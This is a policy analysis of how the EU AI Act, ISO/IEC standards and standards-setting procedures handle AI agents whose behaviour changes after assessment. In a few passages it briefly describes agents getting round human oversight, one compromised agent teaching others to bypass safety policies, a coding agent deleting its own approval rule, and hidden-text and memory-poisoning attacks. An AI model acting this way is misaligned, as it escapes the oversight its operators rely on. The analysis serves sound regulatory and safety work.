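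Changes to an agent's memory are probably the hardest to track. A saved note doesn't alter the model's parameters, but the agent may read it before every later decision. Even a complete list of notes may not show which one changed the agent's behavior.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), also covers changes to safeguards and staffing, such as replacing an output filter or changing the arrangements for human oversight. An agent can become riskier because the person who used to check its work has moved to another job.

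### What the existing texts cover

The AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines continuous learning as incremental training of a system while it is in operation. This covers an agent that keeps updating its parameters, but it is unclear whether it covers one whose parameters stay fixed while it writes notes for later use.

The vocabulary also has a scale of automation, from level 0 (a person fully controls the system) to level 6 (autonomy). At level 5, full automation, a system can perform its entire mission without external intervention. At level 6, it can also change its goals or intended domain of use without outside control. The levels describe how independently a system works, not how much it has changed since an assessment, so even a level 1 assistant could receive a new model every month.

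ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, covers change more fully. An organisation must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. Its controls also cover monitoring a system's performance in use. But the organisation decides which changes are significant and how closely to monitor. Nannini and colleagues add that the standard addresses risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risk to people outside it. This slightly overstates the difference, because the standard also requires an assessment of a system's impact on individuals and society.

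The AI Act has the most precise rule. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if

unforeseen AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

A change is "unforeseen" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. A planned change doesn't count as substantial, however large it is, but the system must still meet the Act's requirements afterwards.

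Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer continues to use it. For systems that continue to learn, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* clarifies that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

The recital is stricter than Article 3(23) in that it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, while the article covers only changes that do affect it. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the article's narrower wording probably prevails. A provider that can't measure the effect of a change still has good reason to be cautious.

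### A hiring agent under the legal test

An ordinary refund agent isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants is. CERRE discusses a hiring system that a vendor assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs and then sold to a retailer. Suppose this system is an agent that reads applications, looks up qualifications, ranks candidates and books interviews.

In ordinary use, the agent chooses among its documented tools and retrieves a job description before it ranks anyone, which is foreseen behaviour if the vendor tested and documented it. Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable, so a law that relies on a fixed intended purpose can't deal with them properly. But Article 3(23) requires the vendor to foresee changes to the system, not every step it takes. The vendor can test the agent on 1,000 varied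 applications without predicting the order of its searches.

The retailer's HR department then retrains the ranking model on the latest 12 months of applications. CERRE treats this as an ambiguous case, because the results may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor's assessment specified the schedule, the kind of data and the largest acceptable shift, retraining within those limits is a foreseen change. If the retraining exceeds those limits, the exemption no longer applies, and the retailer has to check whether the change affects compliance.

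HR may also lower the score candidates need for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. Since the vendor built the setting, it could have tested the whole range of scores in advance.

A change to a new underlying model is harder to foresee. The vendor may have planned to update the model, but it couldn't have tested one that didn't exist yet, so a general statement that updates will happen seems too weak. The vendor would have a better case if its assessment specified the tests that any new model must pass.

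The clearest case in CERRE's example is a change of purpose, when the retailer starts using the system to evaluate employees for promotion. The retailer also gives the system attendance and performance data and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification. Because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it. The Act doesn't appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the vendor to give a new provider the technical documentation, information about known failure modes and testing access it needs.

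Now suppose that the retailer changes nothing, but the agent keeps notes on recruiters' decisions. Over several months, it records that they tend to reject people with career breaks, and it starts ranking such people lower. If the vendor didn't foresee this and the rankings no longer meet the Act's requirements, the change seems to meet the legal test for a substantial modification. But nobody can say which note made the change substantial, so nobody knows when the vendor should have reassessed the agent.

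Adaptation therefore counts as foreseen only within the limits the vendor assessed, which gives the vendor a reason to set broad limits. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. But a vendor can't meaningfully assess a statement like "the agent will adapt to the employer's preferences" without specifying how far the agent may adapt.

A new assessment can also be less work than it sounds. Under the Blue Guide, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change doesn't affect. Providers of hiring agents carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body.

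### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. They argue that an assessment covers a range of behaviour, so the provider has to show that the agent is still within that range and notice when it leaves. A provider that can't distinguish a lasting shift from ordinary variation can't do either, so it fails the requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight, logging and monitoring, even if the agent hasn't become more dangerous.

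Ordinary variation makes it harder to detect a change in an agent. Suppose the hiring agent shortlisted 30% of applicants in its assessment, and the vendor now tests it every week on 200 applications drawn at random from a large collection. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so a weekly result between about 24% and 36% would be normal. A real rise to 33% could go unnoticed for weeks. With 5,000 applications, the normal range would narrow to between about 29% and 31%, and the vendor would probably notice the rise at once.

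Even then, the vendor wouldn't know the cause. To find it, the vendor would have to restore the agent's earlier memory, tools and instructions and rerun the same applications. Nannini and colleagues argue that without records that allow this, a provider can't measure whether a substantial modification has taken place.

They prematurely describe their conclusion as the current legal position. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, those requirements don't prevent anyone from selling such an agent. The Commission also calls its views on regulating agents "only preliminary".

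The argument is stronger as a forecast, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". An agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions has little that can drift. It is unclear how many agents lack these limits. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Rath, whose Agent Stability Index suggests that drift can be measured in groups of agents. But they add that current monitoring isn't designed to detect the uneven way drift develops, and that validated methods for evaluating groups of agents barely exist. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, an article from the law firm Bristows, agrees that agents are especially likely to trigger the rule on substantial modification, but it draws on the same paper, so it adds little independent support.

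A provider could argue that it doesn't need to trace every change if it strictly limits what the agent can do. Osmond and Jego emphasise that an agent's reach depends on its prompts, its permissions and the code around the model. An agent without access to the payroll system can't start changing salaries. This argument is good when the danger comes from the agent's actions, but weaker when it comes from the agent's judgement. The hiring agent could become unfair to people with career breaks without using any new permissions.

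### Self-modification and "science fiction"

In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues define "full autonomy" as level 5 on the ISO/IEC scale. Level 6 describes a system capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or its goals" without outside control, which they consider "the domain of science fiction".

This fits awkwardly with the rest of their paper. Their hardest category of drift includes agents that combine tools to go beyond their documented uses, and agents that develop ways around human oversight. They also cite Shapira and colleagues' tests of deployed agents, in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies.

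CERRE describes a related practical problem for regulators. A company might connect a general-purpose agent to its internal systems, and the agent might then contribute to a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to such an agent.

An agent like this has entered a new domain of use without anyone deciding that it should. It has not necessarily adopted new goals or escaped control, since the company could still remove its access. These cases fall short of level 6, but they are close enough that "science fiction" is a misleading description.

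Simpler kinds of self-modification don't require new goals. A coding agent that can edit its own instruction file could delete the line requiring it to ask before running a program, just to finish a task faster.

AI systems are also helping to develop their successors. METR, which examined research at Anthropic in 2026, guessed that this help explained most of the company's recent acceleration. People at the company still decide what to release, so this differs from a deployed agent rewriting itself. But if suppliers' models improve faster, each update may change an agent more, and the agent's provider may have to test new versions more often.

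### Records, triggers and monitoring

Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum set of measures for providers. A provider would regularly save versions of the agent's memory, tools and policies, and compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a reassessment. A written procedure would help the provider decide whether the change was substantial.

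The other measures depend on the version records. If the hiring agent's rankings change in May, the vendor can run the April version on the same applications and compare the results. This may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the April model. Saved memories may also contain applicants' personal data, which the vendor can't keep indefinitely.

A rule for when to reassess an agent needs a measure of how much the agent has changed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, discusses two approaches for modified general-purpose models. One directly compares the models' capabilities or answers, and the other measures change indirectly, from how the model was altered. Commission guidelines already take the indirect approach: a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training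 compute. Compute is easy to count, but it would be a poor trigger for reassessing agents, because saving a memory or adding a payment tool uses no training compute.

Whether an update passes also depends on the baseline. Suppose the hiring agent agrees with experienced recruiters 90% of the time, the vendor allows a drop of up to three percentage points, and each update lowers agreement by one point. Every update passes if the vendor compares it with the previous version, but the fourth fails, at 86%, if the vendor compares it with the original assessment. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it warns about the cost. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. That would suit the technology companies that support its paper series, which include Apple and Microsoft, but running a full assessment for every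 minor fix also seems impractical.

Continuous monitoring can catch unplanned changes, including those in an agent's memory, but only if they affect something the provider measures. The retailer may not know for a year whether the people it hired are good at their jobs, and it may never learn whether the people it rejected would have been.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical devices declare future changes in a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA, the plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact.

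Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews a maker's plan for future changes to a device as part of the application to sell it. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out each planned change without another application. For example, a company whose software checks brain scans for signs of stroke might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans.

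The FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024, 20 months after the draft. In the EU, it is unclear how the AI Act and the medical device rules together apply to devices that keep learning after they go on sale, according to *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells.

However, the American plans remove the need for a new application only for the changes they cover, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. A company can describe a retraining schedule in advance, but not a tactic that an agent develops later.

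It could still limit where such tactics come from. The hiring agent's vendor could let the agent remember interview times but not the reasons for rejecting applicants, and could clear its memory every 30 days. The agent would then adapt less to each employer, which some customers would dislike.

A change plan for one system can also miss effects on another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update covered by the first system's plan makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, because its developers tested it with the old estimates. Agents that pass work to one another could have the same problem.

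The FDA's model also depends on an outside reviewer. For the hiring agent, the vendor would set the limits, test the agent against them, and judge whether a later change exceeded them. A national authority could investigate, but probably only after the agent was in use. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

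## What happened in Europe when a law depended on late standards?

The EU planned to apply most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and expected companies to have European standards to follow by then. No such standard had legal effect by that date. The first one, on quality management, gained legal effect ten weeks later. By then the EU had postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

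### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same. For example, it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't specify how to test whether they can.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to fill in this detail. The Commission described the process in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request that names the legal requirements to cover. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote. Once a standard is finished, the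 Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation gives the standard legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. If the vendor of a hiring agent follows a cited standard on human oversight, an authority that thinks recruiters can't really oversee the agent has to prove it. Without such a standard, the vendor has to work out what the Act requires and show that its own design meets those requirements.

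Companies don't have to use harmonised standards, and following one creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. For example, a vendor that follows the quality management standard is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirements.

A missing standard can also prevent a manufacturer from assessing its own product, which is cheaper than using an outside assessor. Some EU product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, for all the Act's requirements on such systems. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor.

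### Two missed deadlines

The Commission issued its first request in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). It asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and another in August 2025.

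The timetable was probably never realistic. It allowed just under two years for ten subjects, while ISO and IEC took about 44 months to produce their AI risk guidance alone. JTC 21 also had to start while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final law.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Committees usually try to settle scope early, so these drafts were probably far from finished.

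Europe could have saved time by adopting an existing international standard, as its agreements with ISO allow. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. It rejected the standard because of basic differences between the two texts in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, EN 18286, which came out 31 months after ISO/IEC 42001.

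### The emergency measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments, and a public enquiry would follow as usual. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the formal vote that normally comes next. They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

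CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a temporary response to urgent demand. They pointed out that all national members and other interested parties could still comment during the enquiry. They had also consulted the "Annex III organisations", four groups that receive EU funding to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work.

A faster process could even help some of these groups. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the groups' main difficulties include long procedures and the cost of taking part. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, and AI is only a small part of that work. Small companies also have good reason to want standards soon, because they are less able to pay lawyers to interpret the Act.

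The case against the measures is that they moved the drafting to a smaller group and left everyone else to comment on its work. Choosing experts who were already active may also have favoured organisations that could afford to attend regularly.

Skipping the formal vote matters less than skipping the step before it, because countries can usually only accept or reject a text in the final vote. In the earlier step, a committee would normally deal with comments from the enquiry. Under the emergency measures, those comments wait for the next version. If a country pointed out during the enquiry that a robustness test didn't work, CEN and CENELEC could still publish it unchanged. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately after publication, but companies might have to use the faulty test for years.

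The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard. But it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if CEN and CENELEC followed the required procedure and the standard matches the law. It might therefore notice a missing legal requirement but overlook a weak test.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

An earlier dispute concerned who writes the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't see who was taking part. The group argued that the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings should be public, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest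 in disclosing them.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, she questioned the Commission about its role in monitoring the standards and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission answered in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments don't apply to drafts or minutes. It also said it couldn't disclose the experts' employers because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

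The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. This objection to the ban is reasonable, but CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone.

The evidence on industry dominance is also weak. A survey that JTC 21 launched in March 2025 found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. But "independents" could include consultants who work for AI companies, and a headcount doesn't show who does most of the drafting. Outsiders can't easily check the results, which are on a platform that requires a login.

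In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. However, she encouraged the Commission to press these bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

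The finding of no maladministration doesn't settle the argument over the emergency measures, because the complaint came three months before them and the finding applies to the Commission rather than to CEN and CENELEC.

### One standard cited, nine areas to go

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard under the AI Act in July 2026. The standard sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July. The database also confirms that the standard gained legal effect through its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced this on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

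When CEN and CENELEC explained the emergency measures in October 2025, they were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286. Going from enquiry to publication therefore took about nine months, half as long as for ISO/IEC 27090, the guide to attacks on AI systems. But EN 18286 was nearly ready for its enquiry when the technical boards met, so it is weak evidence of how soon the six most delayed drafts will be published.

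The consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the result. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC said it expected stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and noted that its experts had contributed from the beginning. Its response to the six drafts that the small group took over will be more informative.

By October 2026, only one standard, EN 18286, had been published, and nine of the ten requested areas had none. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC published the rest by the end of 2026 and the Commission worked equally fast, it would cite them around the start of April 2027. Companies would then have eight months to apply the standards before the first high-risk duties begin. A standard published after early September 2027 would probably come too late for the start of those duties. These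 dates may be optimistic, because technical tests are likely to be harder to assess than management procedures.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the postponement. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

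The new start dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were a major cause of the change but not the only one. In the recitals, the European Union listed them first, but it also cited delays in setting up national authorities and in preparing common specifications and guidance. It concluded that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs too much. The Commission, which is responsible for common specifications, had told the Ombudsman only five months earlier that it wasn't planning any.

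The dates are now fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The European Commission originally proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the same two dates. This would have protected companies from having to comply without standards, but it would also have given opponents of the duties a reason to slow the committee down, and companies wouldn't have known when to prepare. With fixed dates they can plan, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice as in 2026.

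Because of the postponement, more systems may also avoid the duties after they begin. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. A vendor could launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it to new employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

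This exemption may work badly for agents. A new underlying model would probably count as a significant change in design, but it is much less clear whether a year of accumulated memory would. An agent could therefore keep its exemption after its behaviour had changed considerably.

Agents will probably also be much more capable when the duties begin. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months held for the 16 months of the first delay, the tasks that agents can complete would become about 22 times as long.

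### What the standards cover for agents

None of the ten areas is specific to agents, but several are relevant to them. A logging standard could help an investigator find out why an agent did something, and a human oversight standard could specify when a person must approve an agent's action. The standards cover only high-risk systems, so they normally wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent.

Outsiders can't easily check how far the drafts go, because under CEN and CENELEC's rules working documents should not leave the bodies involved. EN 18286 applies to the provider of a hiring agent, as to any other provider of a high-risk system, but it covers how the provider manages its work. A company would normally look elsewhere for a test of prompt injection or a limit on tool use. The cybersecurity standard is a more natural place for those, but Nannini and colleagues noted that its drafts had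 not caught up with OWASP's list.

The Commission's criteria may make such tests harder to write. The Commission checks whether a standard's tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. These criteria are sensible for a text with legal effect, but they are hard to meet for agents, whose steps can vary from one run to the next.

Regulation 2026/1744 mentions agents in a list of codes. The independent bodies that assess high-risk systems use these codes to show which technologies they are competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another covers generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models. Most current agents are built on such models and so seem to fit the second code, which makes it unclear which agents the first would cover.

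The Commission can amend this list in response to technical progress, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It could give agents a separate code much faster than JTC 21 could write a standard for them. But a separate code would only help to identify qualified assessors, who would still need to know what to test.

### What companies can use in the meantime

The EU has three fallbacks, which differ in who writes them and what legal protection they offer.

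| Document | Who writes it | Benefit to a company that follows it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity, once cited | One cited |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | None planned in February 2026 |
| Guidelines | The Commission | A better idea of how the Commission interprets the Act | Further guidance due in August and September 2027 |
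| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts, with input from companies and others | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption | In use since 2025 |

The closest substitute for harmonised standards is common specifications, which are technical requirements that the European Commission can adopt itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Article 41 of the Act gives them the same presumption of conformity, although the Commission calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards" when it compares those standards with codes of practice.

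The Commission is reluctant to use this power because it values the technical knowledge and agreement that standards committees provide. It said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate, but that doesn't cover a standard that is very late, since there would be nothing finished to assess. If important drafts were still missing in early 2027, it would make sense for the Commission to start writing specifications for those areas, even if it later withdrew them in favour of a standard.

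Guidelines are easier to produce than standards, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it could use them to fill gaps left by the delay. The amended Act requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine its duties with those of other product laws. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Guidelines can make the law easier to follow, but a company that uses them is not presumed to have complied if an authority or court disagrees.

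The code of practice is for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and most agents. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act didn't cover these models. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them later, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them, so the code is the main practical tool available.

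Independent experts wrote the code in about nine months, and it came out in July 2025, shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began. JTC 21's first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard, because the code didn't need approval from national standards bodies and has less legal effect.

Some guidance on the code also came later. One of the code's commitments requires a company to divide responsibility for serious risks into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed how companies should interpret this commitment and provided a detailed checklist, but it came out in October 2026, 15 months after the code. Companies that signed in 2025 had no such advice for more than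 a year.

The code also does little for a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. The amended Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the provider of a high-risk system. This should help the vendor of a hiring agent understand the model. But until the remaining standards arrive, the vendor has to decide for itself how to test the agent's use of tools and how much of the agent's work a recruiter should check.

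## How can formal standards bodies publish and revise faster?

If someone has already written a good text, ISO and IEC can turn it into an international standard in about five months. They and IEEE have several routes that are faster than their usual process, which remove a drafting stage, a ballot or some of the votes a document needs. None of these routes helps a committee work out what a good test for an agent would be. Writing a standard for agents in separate parts would probably be more useful, because a committee could then update a list of attacks without reopening the rest of the standard.

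### Skipping a stage

Skipping the committee stage of an ISO/IEC project saves about 12 weeks, eight for comments and four to compile them, and more if the draft would have needed a second round. The committee used to have to agree to this, but since October 2026 the chair can decide, according to ISO's summary of the new Directives (ISO, 2026). ISO/IEC advise against skipping the stage if doing so could compromise consensus or the quality of the document. The draft still needs the usual majorities in the enquiry vote, but countries outside the working group may first see the text when it is already hard to change.

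A project can also skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. That saves up to 18 weeks, 12 to circulate the final draft and six to vote on it. Under ISO/IEC's *Consolidated ISO Supplement* (2012), a committee could skip the vote only if no country had voted against the enquiry draft. Now a committee can skip it even if a country objects, but must hold it after a single technical correction, so a committee in a hurry has a reason to leave a known mistake for the next edition.

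A project that goes straight from proposal to enquiry could finish in as little as nine months under the older rules, according to *Komitéarbeid* (2025), a course for committee members run by Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. This only works if the proposer has a nearly complete draft on the first day. ISO has since abolished its separate 18-, 24- and 36-month tracks, so a committee that wants to finish well before the 36-month limit has to set its own target dates.

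### Adopting a text from elsewhere

Until October 2026, ISO and IEC had two main procedures for turning an existing document into an international standard, fast-track and Publicly Available Specification (PAS). The PAS procedure belonged to JTC 1, the joint committee above SC 42, and was open to approved outside organisations. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023), a presentation for the Linux Foundation, compared the PAS procedure's three-month ballot and eight weeks of processing with 24 to 36 months for an ordinary project.

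A single adoption process has replaced both. Committee members first have four weeks to vote on whether to consider the document, and a two-thirds majority must agree. All national bodies then vote for 12 weeks under the usual enquiry rules, and publication can follow within six weeks. The total is 22 weeks, or 30 if an outside consortium must first be recognized as a submitter.

Adoption requires the same majority as any other international standard, but the countries voting can't change the text. If their comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption process ends. The document can then go through the ordinary process, unless its owner ruled that out when submitting it.

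Preparation can also take much longer than the votes. In July 2023 OASIS, a consortium that writes open standards, was preparing to submit CSAF, a format for announcing security flaws in software. It warned its committee that all of JTC 1 would vote in the official ballot, rather than the security experts in SC 27, and that substantive technical changes would not be accepted. OASIS therefore wanted to show SC 27 a draft of its explanatory report in advance. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) came out 19 months later, in February 2025.

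Content Credentials, an example closer to AI, is a format for recording where a picture or video came from, which can help people recognise AI-generated material. A coalition of companies developed it, and ISO put it on the fast track, as ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* describes. Adopting industry specifications in this way would suit agents' message formats and methods of proving identity, because companies can build and test these before a committee votes. It would be riskier for limits on what agents may do, since the companies that wrote the limits would also have to obey them.

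### Documents that need less agreement

ISO and IEC also publish documents that rank below an international standard. A set of tests for agents that received 20 votes in favour and 10 against would fail as an international standard under the one-quarter rule, but it would pass as a Technical Specification, which needs only two-thirds in favour. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) needs a simple majority, so 16 of the 30 votes would be enough.

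A **Technical Specification** can contain requirements, but under ISO/IEC rules it needs only one eight-week ballot, instead of the enquiry and final votes that together take 18 weeks for a full standard. The committee then has up to 16 weeks to submit the text for publication, so a finished draft could come out in about six months. ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a model classifies things, is one example. If a committee can't settle every technical issue in time, it can also publish its draft as a Technical Specification while it keeps working on the full standard.

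A **Publicly Available Specification (PAS)** is for urgent needs. The chair can start the eight-week ballot on an outside organisation's document without asking the committee first, so publication in three or four months seems realistic. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in 2024. A PAS may compete with another on the same subject, but it may not conflict with an international standard.

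A **Technical Report** also needs only a simple majority, but it can't contain requirements or even recommendations. It could describe how refund agents fail, but it couldn't recommend that a shop limit refunds. It isn't always quick either, as the three-year schedule for the one on uncrewed aircraft shows.

An **International Workshop Agreement** requires no national vote. Any organisation can register for the workshop, and the chair judges whether the participants agree. The organisers must announce the workshop at least 90 days in advance, and anyone affected has eight weeks afterwards to appeal, so the process takes at least about five months. ISO used this route for its net-zero guidelines in 2022. Standard Norge, in its comparison of the European equivalents, notes that a workshop agreement represents "specific" interests, while the other documents represent all interests. The participants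 may have most of the expertise, but they may also all work for companies that sell agents.

A Technical Specification seems the best of these for a new method of testing agents. Laboratories could use it while the science is still uncertain, and more than a bare majority of countries would have accepted it.

### Amendments and early revision

Amending a standard instead of revising it may save little time, as the AI vocabulary's amendment on generative AI shows. The amendment's European version is due on 17 March 2027, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), almost 41 months after ISO and IEC registered the project. By comparison, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024) planned 36 months to revise the whole of ISO/IEC 27004, a standard on measuring information security.

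The comparison is a little unfair, because 36 months is the planned time and the international version of the amendment may come out before the European one. But an amendment goes through the same stages, so it can only be quicker if people agree more easily on a smaller text.

Starting the next amendment or revision while the current one is still at the enquiry stage can save far more time. SC 42 started the vocabulary's second amendment three weeks before the enquiry vote on the first closed. It also has a second amendment under way for its standard on machine-learning systems, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*. Each standard will then have used both its permitted amendments.

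Amending an IEEE standard requires a new project and the usual ballot, so it can still be slow. IEEE has kept its Wi-Fi standard current through amendments for decades, and the amendment behind Wi-Fi 6 took nearly seven years. For subjects that aren't ready for a standard, IEEE's Industry Connections programme lets companies and researchers write reports and try out ideas together. These reports don't need a standards ballot, so they represent only the agreement of the people who wrote them.

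### A stable core with parts that change

A different approach is to split a standard into a core and annexes. The core contains the lasting duties, and a committee rarely changes it. The annexes contain the details that will change, namely the list of threats and the test methods, and a smaller group can update them.

ISO and IEC already prefer requirements that describe a result over ones that describe a design, which suits the core. A requirement that "the agent cannot pay out more than its daily limit" would still make sense after several changes of technology, while "the agent must use an output filter" might not.

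Here is how this could work for a standard on agents that can spend money or change records, such as the refund agent.

| Part | What it contains | Who may change it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | List every external action; set a limit for each action and for the total; enforce limits outside the model; let the owner withdraw permissions; keep logs; delay payments that are hard to reverse; test against the current threat list | National bodies, through a full revision | About every five years |
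| Threat list | Known attacks, such as hidden text in a customer's message or a false note in the agent's memory, with an example of each | A maintenance team proposes entries and national bodies vote on them | Twice a year |
| Test methods | How to run each attack, how many times, and what counts as a failure | The same team and voters, after two laboratories get consistent results | Once a year |

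The annexes should be separate publications, and the core should refer to the latest version of each. If they were part of the same document, each update would need an amendment, and a threat list that changed twice a year would use up both permitted amendments in the first year.

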